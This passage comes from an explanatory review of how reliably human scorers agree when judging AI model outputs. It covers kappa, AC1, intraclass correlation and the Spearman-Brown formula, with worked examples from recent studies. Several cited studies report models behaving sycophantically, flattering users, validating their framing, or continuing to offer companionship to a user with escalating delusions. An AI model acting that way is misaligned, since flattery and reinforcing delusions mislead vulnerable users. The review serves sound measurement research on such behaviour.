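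When the behaviour is rarer still, kappa can be low even if the scorers almost always agree. Suppose two scorers judge 100 replies. Both say yes to 1 and no to 95, and each says yes to 2 that the other rejects. They agree on 96% of replies, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which scorers agreed about 13 of 14 AI models. It also reports 0.00 for another attribute on which they agreed about all 14. Perfect agreement normally produces a kappa of 1, so every model must have received the same score. The formula then divides zero by zero, and 0.00 is only a convention. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 for sets in which one scorer gave every item the same answer. Kappa is always zero then, however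 well the other scorer did.

### The dispute over kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called this combination a paradox and described a second one. Suppose two pairs of scorers each agree on 60 of 100 replies. The scorers in the first pair say yes to 60 and 70 replies, and those in the second pair say yes to 60 and 30. The second pair disagrees far more about how common the behaviour is, yet its kappa is higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.13.

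Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, blames the way kappa estimates chance agreement. Kappa's baseline treats every answer as if it had nothing to do with the output. Gwet argues that scorers guess only when they are unsure, and that only agreement involving a guess can be due to chance. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so he estimates their frequency from how evenly the answers divide between yes and no. If p is the average share of yeses, he puts the probability that at least one scorer guesses at 4p(1 − p). A guess leads to agreement half of the time, which gives

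chance agreement = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet puts this figure into the same formula as kappa and calls the result AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that chance agreement under AC1 cannot exceed 0.5. For the replies with 96% agreement, p is 0.03 and chance agreement is 0.058, so AC1 = (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96.

The argument for AC1 starts from the scorers' accuracy. Two scorers who each judge 98% of replies correctly would get a kappa of 0.92 if half of the replies flattered the user, but about 0.3 if one in a hundred did. Their kappa approaches zero as flattery becomes rarer still. It seems wrong to call these scorers unreliable because the model behaved well, yet their correct judgements of harmless replies add almost nothing to kappa. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, also object to Krippendorff's alpha on empirical grounds. In an experiment and a simulation,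 the chance agreement that alpha assumes fell as the scoring task became harder. People presumably guess more when a task is hard, so the estimate of chance agreement should rise.

Defenders of kappa and alpha answer that 95 easy negatives are poor evidence that anyone can recognise flattery, since a scorer who wrote "no" 100 times without reading would have matched them too. In *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011), Krippendorff treats the problem as a lack of information, because scores that hardly vary provide little information about reliability, much as a small experiment has little statistical power. In the example, all the evidence about flattery comes from five replies. Kappa would have been 0.56 if the scorers had both said yes to one of the four replies they split on, and −0.02 if they had split on the one reply to which both said yes.

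Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, criticise the formula itself. The quantity 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two unrelated scorers with the same rate of yeses will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given level of agreement it rises as the behaviour becomes rarer. Two people who each marked a random 3% of replies as flattering, without reading any, would agree on about 94% of them and get an AC1 of about 0.94. The real scorers got 0.96. In an example from Vach and Gerke, two scorers each give the rarer answer to 10% of the items, but never to the same items. This is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is 0.76.

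Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but he measures bias against a "true" reliability that he defines with his own model of guessing. As Vach and Gerke say, it is therefore no surprise that AC1 comes closer to it. The model is also implausible when yes and no are equally common, because it then implies that at least one scorer guessed on every reply. The scorers should then agree on only half of the replies, but those in the first example agreed on 80%.

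A lack of variation doesn't always mean the scoring was bad, though. Krippendorff warned in 2004 that such data might come from broken instruments or "coders who fell asleep". Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004), in *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, replied that their pretests had led them to expect little variation, and that the features they were looking for were in fact rare. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that their scorers would have noticed the features whenever they occurred.

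For research on rare behaviours, the defenders of kappa seem to have the better argument, because AC1 can be high even when two scorers never identify the same instance. But a low kappa doesn't rule out a useful comparison between models. The scorers who are right about 89% of replies would mark about 15% as flattering if 5% truly were, and about 19% if 10% were. Their false alarms inflate both rates, but most of the 5-point difference remains.

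Kappa and AC1 measure different things, so researchers should not choose whichever looks better after seeing the results, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns. The two can move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems checked company filings for a particular kind of loan condition. When a change in the rule about which documents counted made positive answers somewhat more common, kappa rose slightly and AC1 fell slightly for all six pairs of systems. Verbal labels such as "substantial", which Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, also do not carry over to AC1, which is usually higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives radiologists the same warning about labels.

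### Graded scales

Weighted kappa has the same problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people graded material extracted from court judgments. For the form of the summaries, they gave the same grade 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the grades were the same. For citation counts, which varied widely, linear kappa was 0.91.

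The intraclass correlation (ICC) also falls when the outputs become more alike, an effect statisticians call *restriction of range*. In the invented study of sycophancy, a real variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.6 gave a consistency ICC of 0.57. If the same scorers read a more uniform set of replies, with a real variance of 0.2 and the same error variance, the ICC would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

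*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) shows how large the drop can be. Four physics instructors marked ten handwritten answers to an exam question, giving 0 to 3 points for each of six skills. The agreement ICC was 0.88 for all ten answers, 0.92 for the seven very good or very bad ones, and 0.28 for the three in the middle. The paper describes these figures as the reliability of an average score, but the marks it publishes show that the figures apply to a single scorer. For the average of the four instructors, the ICC for all ten answers is 0.97.

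Most of the gap between the overall ICC of 0.92 and the middle group's 0.28 comes from the choice of papers. Tang and colleagues conclude that instructors mark partly correct answers less consistently, but their data only partly support this. The standard deviation of the four marks for the same paper was about 2.1 points in the middle group, only slightly more than the 1.7 in the others. The range of average marks differed much more between the groups, running from 11.5 to 14.25 in the middle group and from 4.75 to 18 among the rest. If the instructors had marked the middle papers as precisely as the others, the ICC for that group would still have been only about 0.37. If they had marked all ten papers as imprecisely as the middle ones, the overall ICC would have been about 0.84.

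The figure of 0.28 also rests on three papers and twelve marks. Much of the disagreement was about leniency, since one instructor's marks for these papers averaged 10.7 and another's averaged 14.7. The consistency ICC, which excludes such differences, is 0.54, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.98. In a second round, the instructors marked ten other papers with a more detailed checklist, and the ICC was 0.94 overall and 0.89 for the middle group. The checklist may well have helped, but the papers were different too, so the study can't show how much.

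### Raising a coefficient by adding extreme outputs

Tang and colleagues chose strong, middling and weak papers. That made sense for their purpose, but such a choice can raise a coefficient without any improvement in the scoring. If the researcher in the invented study added 20 blunt replies that plainly deserved a 1 and 20 gushing ones that plainly deserved a 5, the real variance would rise from 0.8 to about 1.35 and the ICC from 0.57 to 0.69, even though the scorers would be no better at judging the original 200 replies. In practice the ICC would probably rise further, because people make fewer mistakes on obvious cases.

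A large effect can have the same result. If the replies within each version of the model have a real variance of 0.8, and the two versions differ by 2 points on average, pooling the replies adds 1.0 to the variance. The ICC is then 0.75, compared with 0.57 within each version. The coefficient is also worth calculating separately for each condition, so that a difference between the models isn't mistaken for the scorers' skill in distinguishing between replies from the same model.

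Adding clear cases is legitimate when the aim is to test whether scorers can recognise a behaviour at all. If only one reply in a hundred flatters the user, adding clear cases may be the only practical way to collect enough positives. But the researcher should report results for that set separately, because ordinary outputs contain fewer positives and probably more borderline cases.

### What to report beside the coefficient

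For yes-or-no questions, researchers can report agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of replies that both scorers marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses from the two scorers. Agreement on no is calculated the same way. The table applies this to four sets of 100 replies. In each set, the two scorers say yes equally often.

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Overall agreement | Agreement on yes | Agreement on no | Kappa | AC1 |
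|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 75 | 20 | 80% | 33% | 88% | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0% | 89% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 95 | 4 | 96% | 33% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.96 |

When two scorers say yes equally often, kappa equals agreement on yes plus agreement on no, minus 1, so it is low in the last row despite 98% agreement on no. Separate figures for positives and negatives also explain an example that Gwet uses against kappa, in which two scorers classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree on 94% of the people, but Fleiss's kappa is −0.03. Their agreement is 97% on positives and zero on negatives, because they never classified the same person as negative. The raw counts belong in the paper too, since 33% agreement on yes means little when it comes from five replies.

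For graded scales, a paper should give the standard deviation of the scores in each condition, and preferably how often the scorers used each grade. Without this information, readers cannot interpret a low coefficient, such as the negative alphas that some studies report for models whose behaviour never varied.

The typical error in scale points is also useful, because it doesn't automatically change with the variety of the outputs. It is the square root of the error variance, or √0.6 = 0.77 points in the invented study. Readers can also work it out from the standard deviation of single scores:

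typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

The typical error in the exam study was about 1.8 points on an 18-point scale. A small typical error is not enough by itself, because scorers who gave every reply a 1 would have a typical error of zero. Errors can also look small near the ends of a scale, where there is less room to disagree. For example, all four instructors gave one student 18, the highest score the rubric allowed.

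## How well do scorers of model behaviour agree in practice?

Agreement varies widely, even when the same people score the same replies. Across recent studies of model outputs, coefficients range from below 0.2 to above 0.99. For behaviour that matters to safety, such as sycophancy, most lie between about 0.35 and 0.75.

### Four scorers and a user with delusions

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to a user who gradually becomes psychotic. They wrote 30 messages, one per day, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. On day 1 he asks whether companies track his data. By day 18 he wonders whether other people's failure to notice the manipulation proves that it works, and on day 30 he asks the chatbot whether it is his ally. They sent the same messages to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic,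 Google and DeepSeek. Claude Opus 4.1 ended its conversation on the last day, leaving 449 replies.

Four trained psychology students each scored every reply (a crossed design), using criteria that a clinical psychologist had written. The main scale, recognition stage, runs from 1 to 4. At stage 1, the model treats the man's worries as questions about technology. At stage 2 it starts to mention his wellbeing, at stage 3 it describes his state in clinical terms, and at stage 4 it makes that its main explanation and keeps to it. Another scale records how certain the model sounds, from 1 to 3, and five more each record whether a particular kind of content is absent, rare or frequent.

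| What the scorers judged | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement ICC, one scorer | Agreement ICC, mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition stage | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Education (facts about technology) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Recommendations | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Certainty | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Emotional support | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
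| Psychoeducation (general facts about mental health) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Flag for advice to leave the chatbot and seek help | 0.17 | – | – |

Some of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. Scorer 1 gave emotional support an average of 2.09, while the others gave it between 1.49 and 1.62, and he was similarly lenient on psychoeducation. Scorer 4 gave psychological interpretation an average of 2.25, while the others gave it between 1.73 and 1.80. The published definitions describe each kind of content but do not specify how much of it counts as "frequent", so each scorer probably set their own threshold.

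Scorer 1 also differed from the others on recognition stage. His average was 2.47, and the others' were between 2.09 and 2.21. His quadratic kappa with each of them was about 0.7, while theirs with one another was 0.91 to 0.95. A difference in severity, which is the explanation Sterna and colleagues give, can account for only a small part of this lower agreement. The panel's median was 1 for 239 replies and 4 for 110, so the scores had a variance of roughly 1.6. With that much variance, raising all of one scorer's scores by 0.38, the largest gap between the averages, would lower a kappa of 0.93 only to about 0.89. Scorer 1 must also have read particular replies differently. Sterna and colleagues used the median of the four scores, which limits the influence of one unusual scorer whatever the cause of the difference.

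They also calculated alpha for individual models. For recognition stage, it was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly negative for the four models that never left stage 1. The scorers agreed most about those four, but alpha was negative only because the scores hardly varied.

The scorers agreed slightly more about when a model changed than about single replies. Single-scorer reliability was 0.84 for the first day of clinical framing and 0.92 for the day on which that framing became stable. For a few models, however, the estimated timing depended heavily on who was scoring. Sterna and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores, then refitted it in a bootstrap that resampled the four scorers. The midpoint of the change stayed between days 4 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.5 but ranged from day 2 to day 23 for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

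#### The scales they dropped

Sterna and colleagues judged the scores for certainty, psychoeducation and emotional support too unreliable to analyse further. They still report results for the last two, which they warn are only indicative, and one of their main findings relies partly on emotional support. The two GPT-5.1 models kept offering the man companionship after adopting a clinical explanation, with average support scores of 2.45 and 2.71 out of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 1.1 and usually advised him to step away from the chatbot.

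The researchers argue that a gap of more than one point is too large to dismiss. That is reasonable, since all four people scored every reply and the reliability of their mean was 0.70. But the GPT-5.1 figures come from only 17 replies, and a coefficient for single replies cannot show whether all four scorers found the same gap. Each scorer's average for each model would show whether they did.

#### The flag they redefined

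The flag was meant for replies that told the man both to end the conversation and to see a mental health professional. Under the written definition, scorers should have marked only the first such reply from each model. With 15 models, nobody should have flagged more than 15 replies, or 3% of the total, but the four scorers flagged 16%, 38%, 6% and 15%. Sterna and colleagues found that the scorers differed on whether advice to seek treatment was enough to flag a reply.

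They split the flag in two instead of dropping it. Level A covers any recommendation of professional help. Level B covers explicit advice to limit or stop using the model, or chatbots in general. One adjudicator went back over the flagged replies, and a second person independently scored a random 20% of them (43 replies). The two agreed on 95.3% of replies for Level B (kappa 0.90) and 83.7% for Level A (kappa 0.68).

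In all nine disagreements, the adjudicator said yes and the second scorer said no. Sterna and colleagues concede that their counts may therefore be "slight overestimates". "Slight" understates the problem for Level A, where the second scorer rejected 7 of the adjudicator's 24 yeses. At that rate, the 118 replies counted as Level A would fall to about 84. The main contrast between models would hold under the stricter reading, because the GPT-5.1 models never gave Level B advice, while each of the three Claude 4.5 models gave it on 23 to 28 days.

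#### Were the scorers blind?

Sterna and colleagues state that the four students scored independently, but not whether the students knew which model had written each reply. The rubric makes full blinding difficult. A reply reaches stage 4 only if the model keeps to its clinical explanation across several replies, so the scorers had to know which replies belonged to the same conversation. Even with the names removed, a scorer who had found a model naive for ten days might expect it to be naive on day 11.

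### Experts scoring professional work and medical advice

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a human professional, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that counts one expert's win against another's tie as half an agreement. Two people choosing at random between win, tie and loss would reach 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, on the grounds that kappa and alpha are less applicable to ordered grades, although weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha are designed for such grades.

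*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark that also uses professional tasks, applied the same measure to pass-or-fail verdicts. Three experts, blind to the model's identity, reached 99.8% agreement and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.996. They checked each piece of work against a list of criteria, each stating an expected value or property, instead of judging which piece was better. The researchers had selected the more important criteria for the study. Criteria such as the correct total in a spreadsheet leave little room for opinion, but they also make the verdict narrower, because a client could still reject a report that passes every check.

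The translation benchmark M-GATE falls between these two. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back again, and scorers judge from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survives. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had three linguists, each with more than ten years' experience, score 300 such translations without seeing one another's scores or those of the AI judges. For most sentences, the linguists also had a written statement of the meaning that had to survive. They still gave the same score just 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.69.

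The researchers chose equal numbers of translations from four quality bands, as rated by the AI judges, and call this "a more stringent test" than everyday scoring. It is probably more stringent for exact agreement, since near-perfect translations are easy to score, but probably not for alpha, which would be lower in normal use, where most translations score near the top.

For medical advice, the largest set of human scores comes from HealthBench, another OpenAI test, in which physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. Most cases had two physicians. Physicians were split in 22.5% of cases, and pairs gave the same verdict about 78% of the time. Because 77% of judgments were "met", chance alone would produce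 about 65% agreement, and kappa is roughly 0.38. HealthBench's developers report lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because their measure gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as the common one.

Differences in physicians' leniency, meaning how often they said "met", accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as physicians' own readings of particular cases plus inconsistency. This overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies. The rate at which physicians split on the same case implies that such disagreement still makes up about 60% of the variance.

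### Sycophancy and emotional support

Studies of sycophancy usually have smaller panels, and the scorers are often the researchers themselves. Klem and Peters had two scorers assess replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong. The scorers did not know which model had written a reply, or whether it came from the public chatbot or the developer interface. Kappa was 0.62 for whether the reply accepted the user's framing of the situation, 0.56 for whether it validated the user, and only 0.36 for whether it softened its criticism. The scorers disagreed about softened criticism in about one reply in four, but they found similar overall rates, 26% and 30%, and comparisons between models use the overall rate.

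Scorers tend to agree better on whether a model gave in than on how it did so. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, three of its authors reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.87 on whether a reply was sycophantic. When scorers had to name how the reasoning had drifted, pairs of them reached only 0.35 to 0.46. Keough found a similar drop within his family panel, from a mean kappa of 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict to 0.21 for the 1–5 score. His two figures are not quite comparable, because the first leaves out a pair of scorers whose kappa was undefined. Counting that pair as zero would lower the mean to 0.52. Part of the drop may also come from using unweighted kappa on a five-point scale.

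| Study | Scorers | Outputs | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Three experts per output | Work on 208 tasks | Win, tie or loss against a professional | 70.8% |
| Singh and colleagues | Three experts | Work on 50 tasks | Pass or fail on each criterion | Kappa 0.996 |
| Burkert and colleagues | Three linguists | 300 translations | Meaning preserved, 1–5 | Alpha 0.69 |
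| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | 29,511 cases | Criterion met or not | Kappa about 0.38 |
| Klem and Peters | Two | 100 replies | Three yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.36 to 0.62 |
| *Talked Out of the Truth* | Three authors | 200 outputs | Sycophantic or not; type of drift | Kappa 0.87; 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Keough | Five, including the author | 73 replies | Sycophantic or not; 1–5 score | Kappa 0.58; 0.21 |

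Other recent studies found agreement in the same range. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), five authors scored 300 replies, with three scoring each reply, and agreed 75.2% of the time. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), two authors and an outsider classified 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, with an alpha of 0.67. In *SpecEval* (2025), crowd workers judged whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules for its models. Their kappas were low, which the paper attributes to most replies following the rules.

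### What makes scorers agree?

Much of the evidence fits the simplest explanation, which is that people agree about concrete, visible features and disagree about tone. Agreement was nearly perfect for factual checks and high for explicit advice to stop using a chatbot, but low for certainty, emotional support and softened criticism.

There are exceptions, however. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 replies to people in distress. They agreed most on how far a reply soothed the user (kappa 0.80) and least on how far it endorsed the user's view (0.40). But Sterna and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.35 for emotional support, which is close to soothing. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed least often, in 19% of cases, on criteria about hedging, meaning how a reply expresses uncertainty. The certainty scale in the delusion study had a concrete rubric, which listed "may"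 and "might" as signs of low certainty and "this is" as a sign of high certainty. A long reply can easily contain all of these, and the published definitions give no rule for weighing them.

Agreement therefore seems to depend less on the subject of a scale than on whether the rubric explains how to turn what scorers notice into a score. Recognition stage is hardly a concrete property, but each of its four steps has a description that separates it from the next, while "rare" and "frequent" have no such boundary. The flag's history also supports this, since agreement became high once Level B covered a single kind of advice.

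The coefficients can also mislead, because alpha is lower when most answers are the same, even if scorers agree just as often. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, alpha was lowest (0.46) for whether the user had given the model a cue to agree with, which sounds like the easiest of the study's three criteria. It was highest (0.72) for whether the model's shift towards the user had made the reply worse. Scorers agreed on 81% of cues, which with an alpha of 0.46 implies that chance alone would produce 64% agreement. The equivalent figure for the criterion with the highest alpha is 55%, so lopsided answers explain part of the gap between the two alphas.

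Missing information also causes disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench prompts that physicians had sorted by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Scorers split in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They split in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself, about the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. The effect is clear but explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

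Incomplete replies can be even harder to score than incomplete questions. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people labelled 48 replies from a sycophancy test as correct, incorrect or erroneous. Their mean kappa was 0.63 for the 38 complete replies and 0.14 for the ten that a length limit had cut off. Ten replies are too few for a precise figure, but cutting replies off plausibly lowers agreement, because scorers have to guess how they would have ended. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a study of Chinese medical models, describes similar trouble with replies that seem sensible but leave out, for example, when the patient should go to hospital.

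#### Expertise and training

Experts do not reliably agree with each other more than other people do. HealthBench's physicians reached a kappa of about 0.38, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical benchmark. Sterna's psychology students agreed much more than that on recognition stage and less on psychoeducation. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and the variety of the replies differ between studies, but they suggest that professional knowledge cannot make up for a vague question. Experts are still worth having because they can notice errors that a panel of laypeople would all miss.

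Expertise can be a source of disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 replies on eight factors after being calibrated on the rubric. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the safety rules are clearest, and least about ADHD. Their average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on some five-point scales. Each could explain their scores with a coherent clinical philosophy, including a view of how directive a chatbot should be with someone at risk.

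The study concludes that neither averaging nor a larger panel can resolve this kind of disagreement. That is right if the aim is to find out which philosophy is correct. But averaging scores from more psychiatrists would still give a steadier estimate of how the profession would score a reply, which is what a researcher needs for many comparisons between models.

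## How much more reliable is the average of several scorers than one?

The reliability gained by averaging several people's scores depends on how reliable one scorer is. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for this gain in 1910. In the delusion study by Sterna and colleagues, for example, the formula explains the increase in reliability from 0.82 for one scorer to 0.95 for the average of four.

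### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose the real differences between outputs have a variance of T, and one scorer's errors have a variance of E. Single-scorer reliability, r, is then T/(T + E). If k scorers rate every output and their errors are unrelated, the variances of those errors add up to kE. Averaging divides the sum of the errors by k, which divides its variance by k², so the error left in the average has a variance of E/k. The real differences keep their full size, since everyone is scoring the same outputs. Therefore

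reliability of the mean = T / (T + E/k)

Only the ratio of T to E matters, so r can replace T and 1 − r can replace E. Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the usual form:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the invented study of sycophancy, T is 0.8 and E is 0.6, leaving out leniency, so r is 0.57. With three scorers the error variance falls to 0.2, and the reliability of the mean is 0.8/1.0 = 0.80.

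| Single-scorer reliability | 1 scorer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The second scorer improves reliability the most, and each further one improves it less. The average of ten scorers who each have a reliability of 0.3 is about as reliable as a single scorer with 0.8, so rewriting a vague rubric may help more than recruiting nine extra people.

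To find how many scorers a target R requires, the researcher can turn the formula around and round the answer up:

k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

For a target reliability of 0.8, the first factor is 4, so the study needs 4 scorers if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.3 and 36 if r is 0.1. For a target of 0.9, the factor is 9 and the study needs 9, 21 and 81 scorers respectively. The average of the scores from Sterna's four students had a reliability of only 0.70 for emotional support, where r was 0.37. With seven similar students, it would have reached 0.80.

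### Does the formula work on real scores?

Many apparent confirmations of the formula are circular. If a researcher calculates the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one scorer and for the mean from the same table, the two values will always fit the formula, because the calculations are algebraically equivalent. A real test has to compare the averages of separate panels.

Wong and Paritosh (2022) ran such a test in *k-Rater Reliability*. They had crowd workers score 353 pairs of words for similarity of meaning in two rounds, collecting 13 scores per pair each time. Krippendorff's alpha between the rounds was 0.574 for single scores and 0.940 for averages of 13 scores, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They also estimated r from two scores per pair, and the resulting predictions matched the measured results well for panels of up to 13.

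Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed a much larger panel of about 80 trained scorers, who had rated the same 140 recordings of people speaking English, nearly all of them learners. For fluency, the average of all the scorers had a reliability of 0.979. Uehara calculated a single-scorer reliability of 0.371 from that figure, so the two numbers can't be used to test the formula. But the scores of any two scorers correlated at 0.40 on average, and from that the formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the full panel's average.

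Even this is a weak test, because with 80 scorers any r between 0.3 and 0.5 gives a reliability between 0.97 and 0.99. The correlation between one scorer and the panel average is more informative. It should be about √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60, and the measured mean was 0.62. If r is 0.371, ten of these scorers would have a reliability of 0.86, and the other 70 would add only 0.12.

#### Choosing the number of scorers from a pilot

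The inverse formula requires a value for r, which researchers rarely know before they start. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, estimated r from a pilot. In their benchmark, an AI model is given a fragment of a shape and asked for the most original drawing that includes it. Crowd workers, who do not know which drawings came from a machine, score each drawing from 1 to 5 for creativity and for how recognizable it is.

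The researchers wanted the average score to have a reliability of at least 0.75, which requires 3(1 − r)/r scorers. Their pilot used 30 drawings and gave an r of 0.33 for creativity, so seven scorers seemed to be enough. Because an estimate from 30 drawings is imprecise, they instead used the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, 0.21, which required 12 scorers. The same method gave eight scorers for recognizability, but they collected 12 scores per drawing on both questions.

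Their caution was justified, because alpha for single creativity scores was 0.25 in the main study, compared with 0.31 in the pilot. The average of 12 scores had a reliability of 0.80. With seven scorers it would have been about 0.70, below the target. The rule is also good for small studies, but the interval came from resampling the drawings, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which people took part in the pilot.

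#### When ten scorers are not enough

In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how many linguists they needed to judge AI-written sentences in Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa. Four models each wrote 100 sentences. Ten native speakers, blind to the source, scored the 400 shuffled sentences from 1 to 7 for how readable and natural they were.

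The researchers calculated the agreement ICC separately for each model, using panels and samples of different sizes. The reliability of the mean reached 0.5 with six linguists and 50 sentences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with five linguists and 35 sentences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the formula, single-scorer reliability for the two models was about 0.14 and 0.17, and a mean with reliability 0.8 would take 20 to 24 linguists. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the reliability of the mean stayed below 0.5 even with ten linguists, so single-scorer reliability was below about 0.09.

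An interview with the lead reviewer explained much of the disagreement about GPT-4o, which had written good sentences in the wrong language, Hausa. Seven linguists gave these sentences average scores of 1.4 or less, while two gave averages of 6.6 or more. According to the lead reviewer, the instructions called for low scores. Adding scorers from the same pool would only have made the average settle between the two groups' scores, at a value that described neither group. DeRenzi and colleagues sensibly recommend more training and early checks on whether scorers are applying the instructions in the same way.

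Restriction of range probably lowered the coefficient for GPT-4o too, since its sentences were in the wrong language and nearly all deserved the same low score. The number of linguists (k) affected reliability more than the number of sentences (N) did, as expected from the formula, which contains k but not N. The formula omits N because reading more sentences makes the estimate of reliability more precise without making any single average more reliable.

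### What the formula assumes

The formula relies on errors being independent, so mistakes that all the scorers share can make the average look more reliable than it is.

Scorers can also lose their independence by seeing one another's scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) discusses SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts scored in two rounds. In the second round, the experts could see one another's first-round scores, and alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The formula would give their average a reliability of 0.68 after the first round and 0.88 after the second. Some of that gain may be genuine, since an expert who sees a colleague's score may notice an overlooked error. But some may be conformity, and agreement that comes from copying provides no new information about the summaries. First-round scores are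 therefore a safer basis for predicting what additional scorers would contribute.

The other assumption is that scorers are interchangeable. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012), it is enough that all scorers respond to the same real differences and have the same error variance. They may differ in leniency if every scorer rates every output. Otherwise, differences in leniency count as error, which in the invented study lowers r from 0.57 to 0.50 and the reliability of three scorers from 0.80 to 0.75.

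Scorers differ in how well they agree with the panel as well as in leniency. In Uehara's speaking study, the median scorer's correlation with the panel average was 0.73 but the mean was only 0.62, so a minority must have agreed with the panel much less than the rest. Such differences matter less in a large panel. Ellis points out that a researcher who doubles a panel of 15 needs only the new 15, taken together, to resemble the old 15, which is plausible if both groups are random samples from the same population. A researcher who adds one person to a panel of two can't rely on this, because that one person may be unlike the first two.

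Adding a second scorer can make the average less reliable than the first scorer alone. Suppose the real variance is 0.8, a careful scorer has an error variance of 0.2, and a careless one has an error variance of 1.0. The careful scorer alone has a reliability of 0.80. The average of the two has an error variance of (0.2 + 1.0)/4 = 0.3 and a reliability of 0.73. Reliability falls whenever the second scorer's error variance is more than three times the first's.

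The assumption is especially doubtful for AI judges from different companies. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five such judges, using the average of one judge's correlations with the other four. The paper calls the result an upper bound because the judges differ. But the result could also be too low if the other four agree more with one another than with that judge.

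A prediction about a larger panel is also meaningful only if more scorers like the current ones exist. Ellis gives the example of a child's parents as scorers, a panel that no researcher can enlarge. Panels made up of a study's own authors have much the same problem.

### What unreliable scores do to an effect

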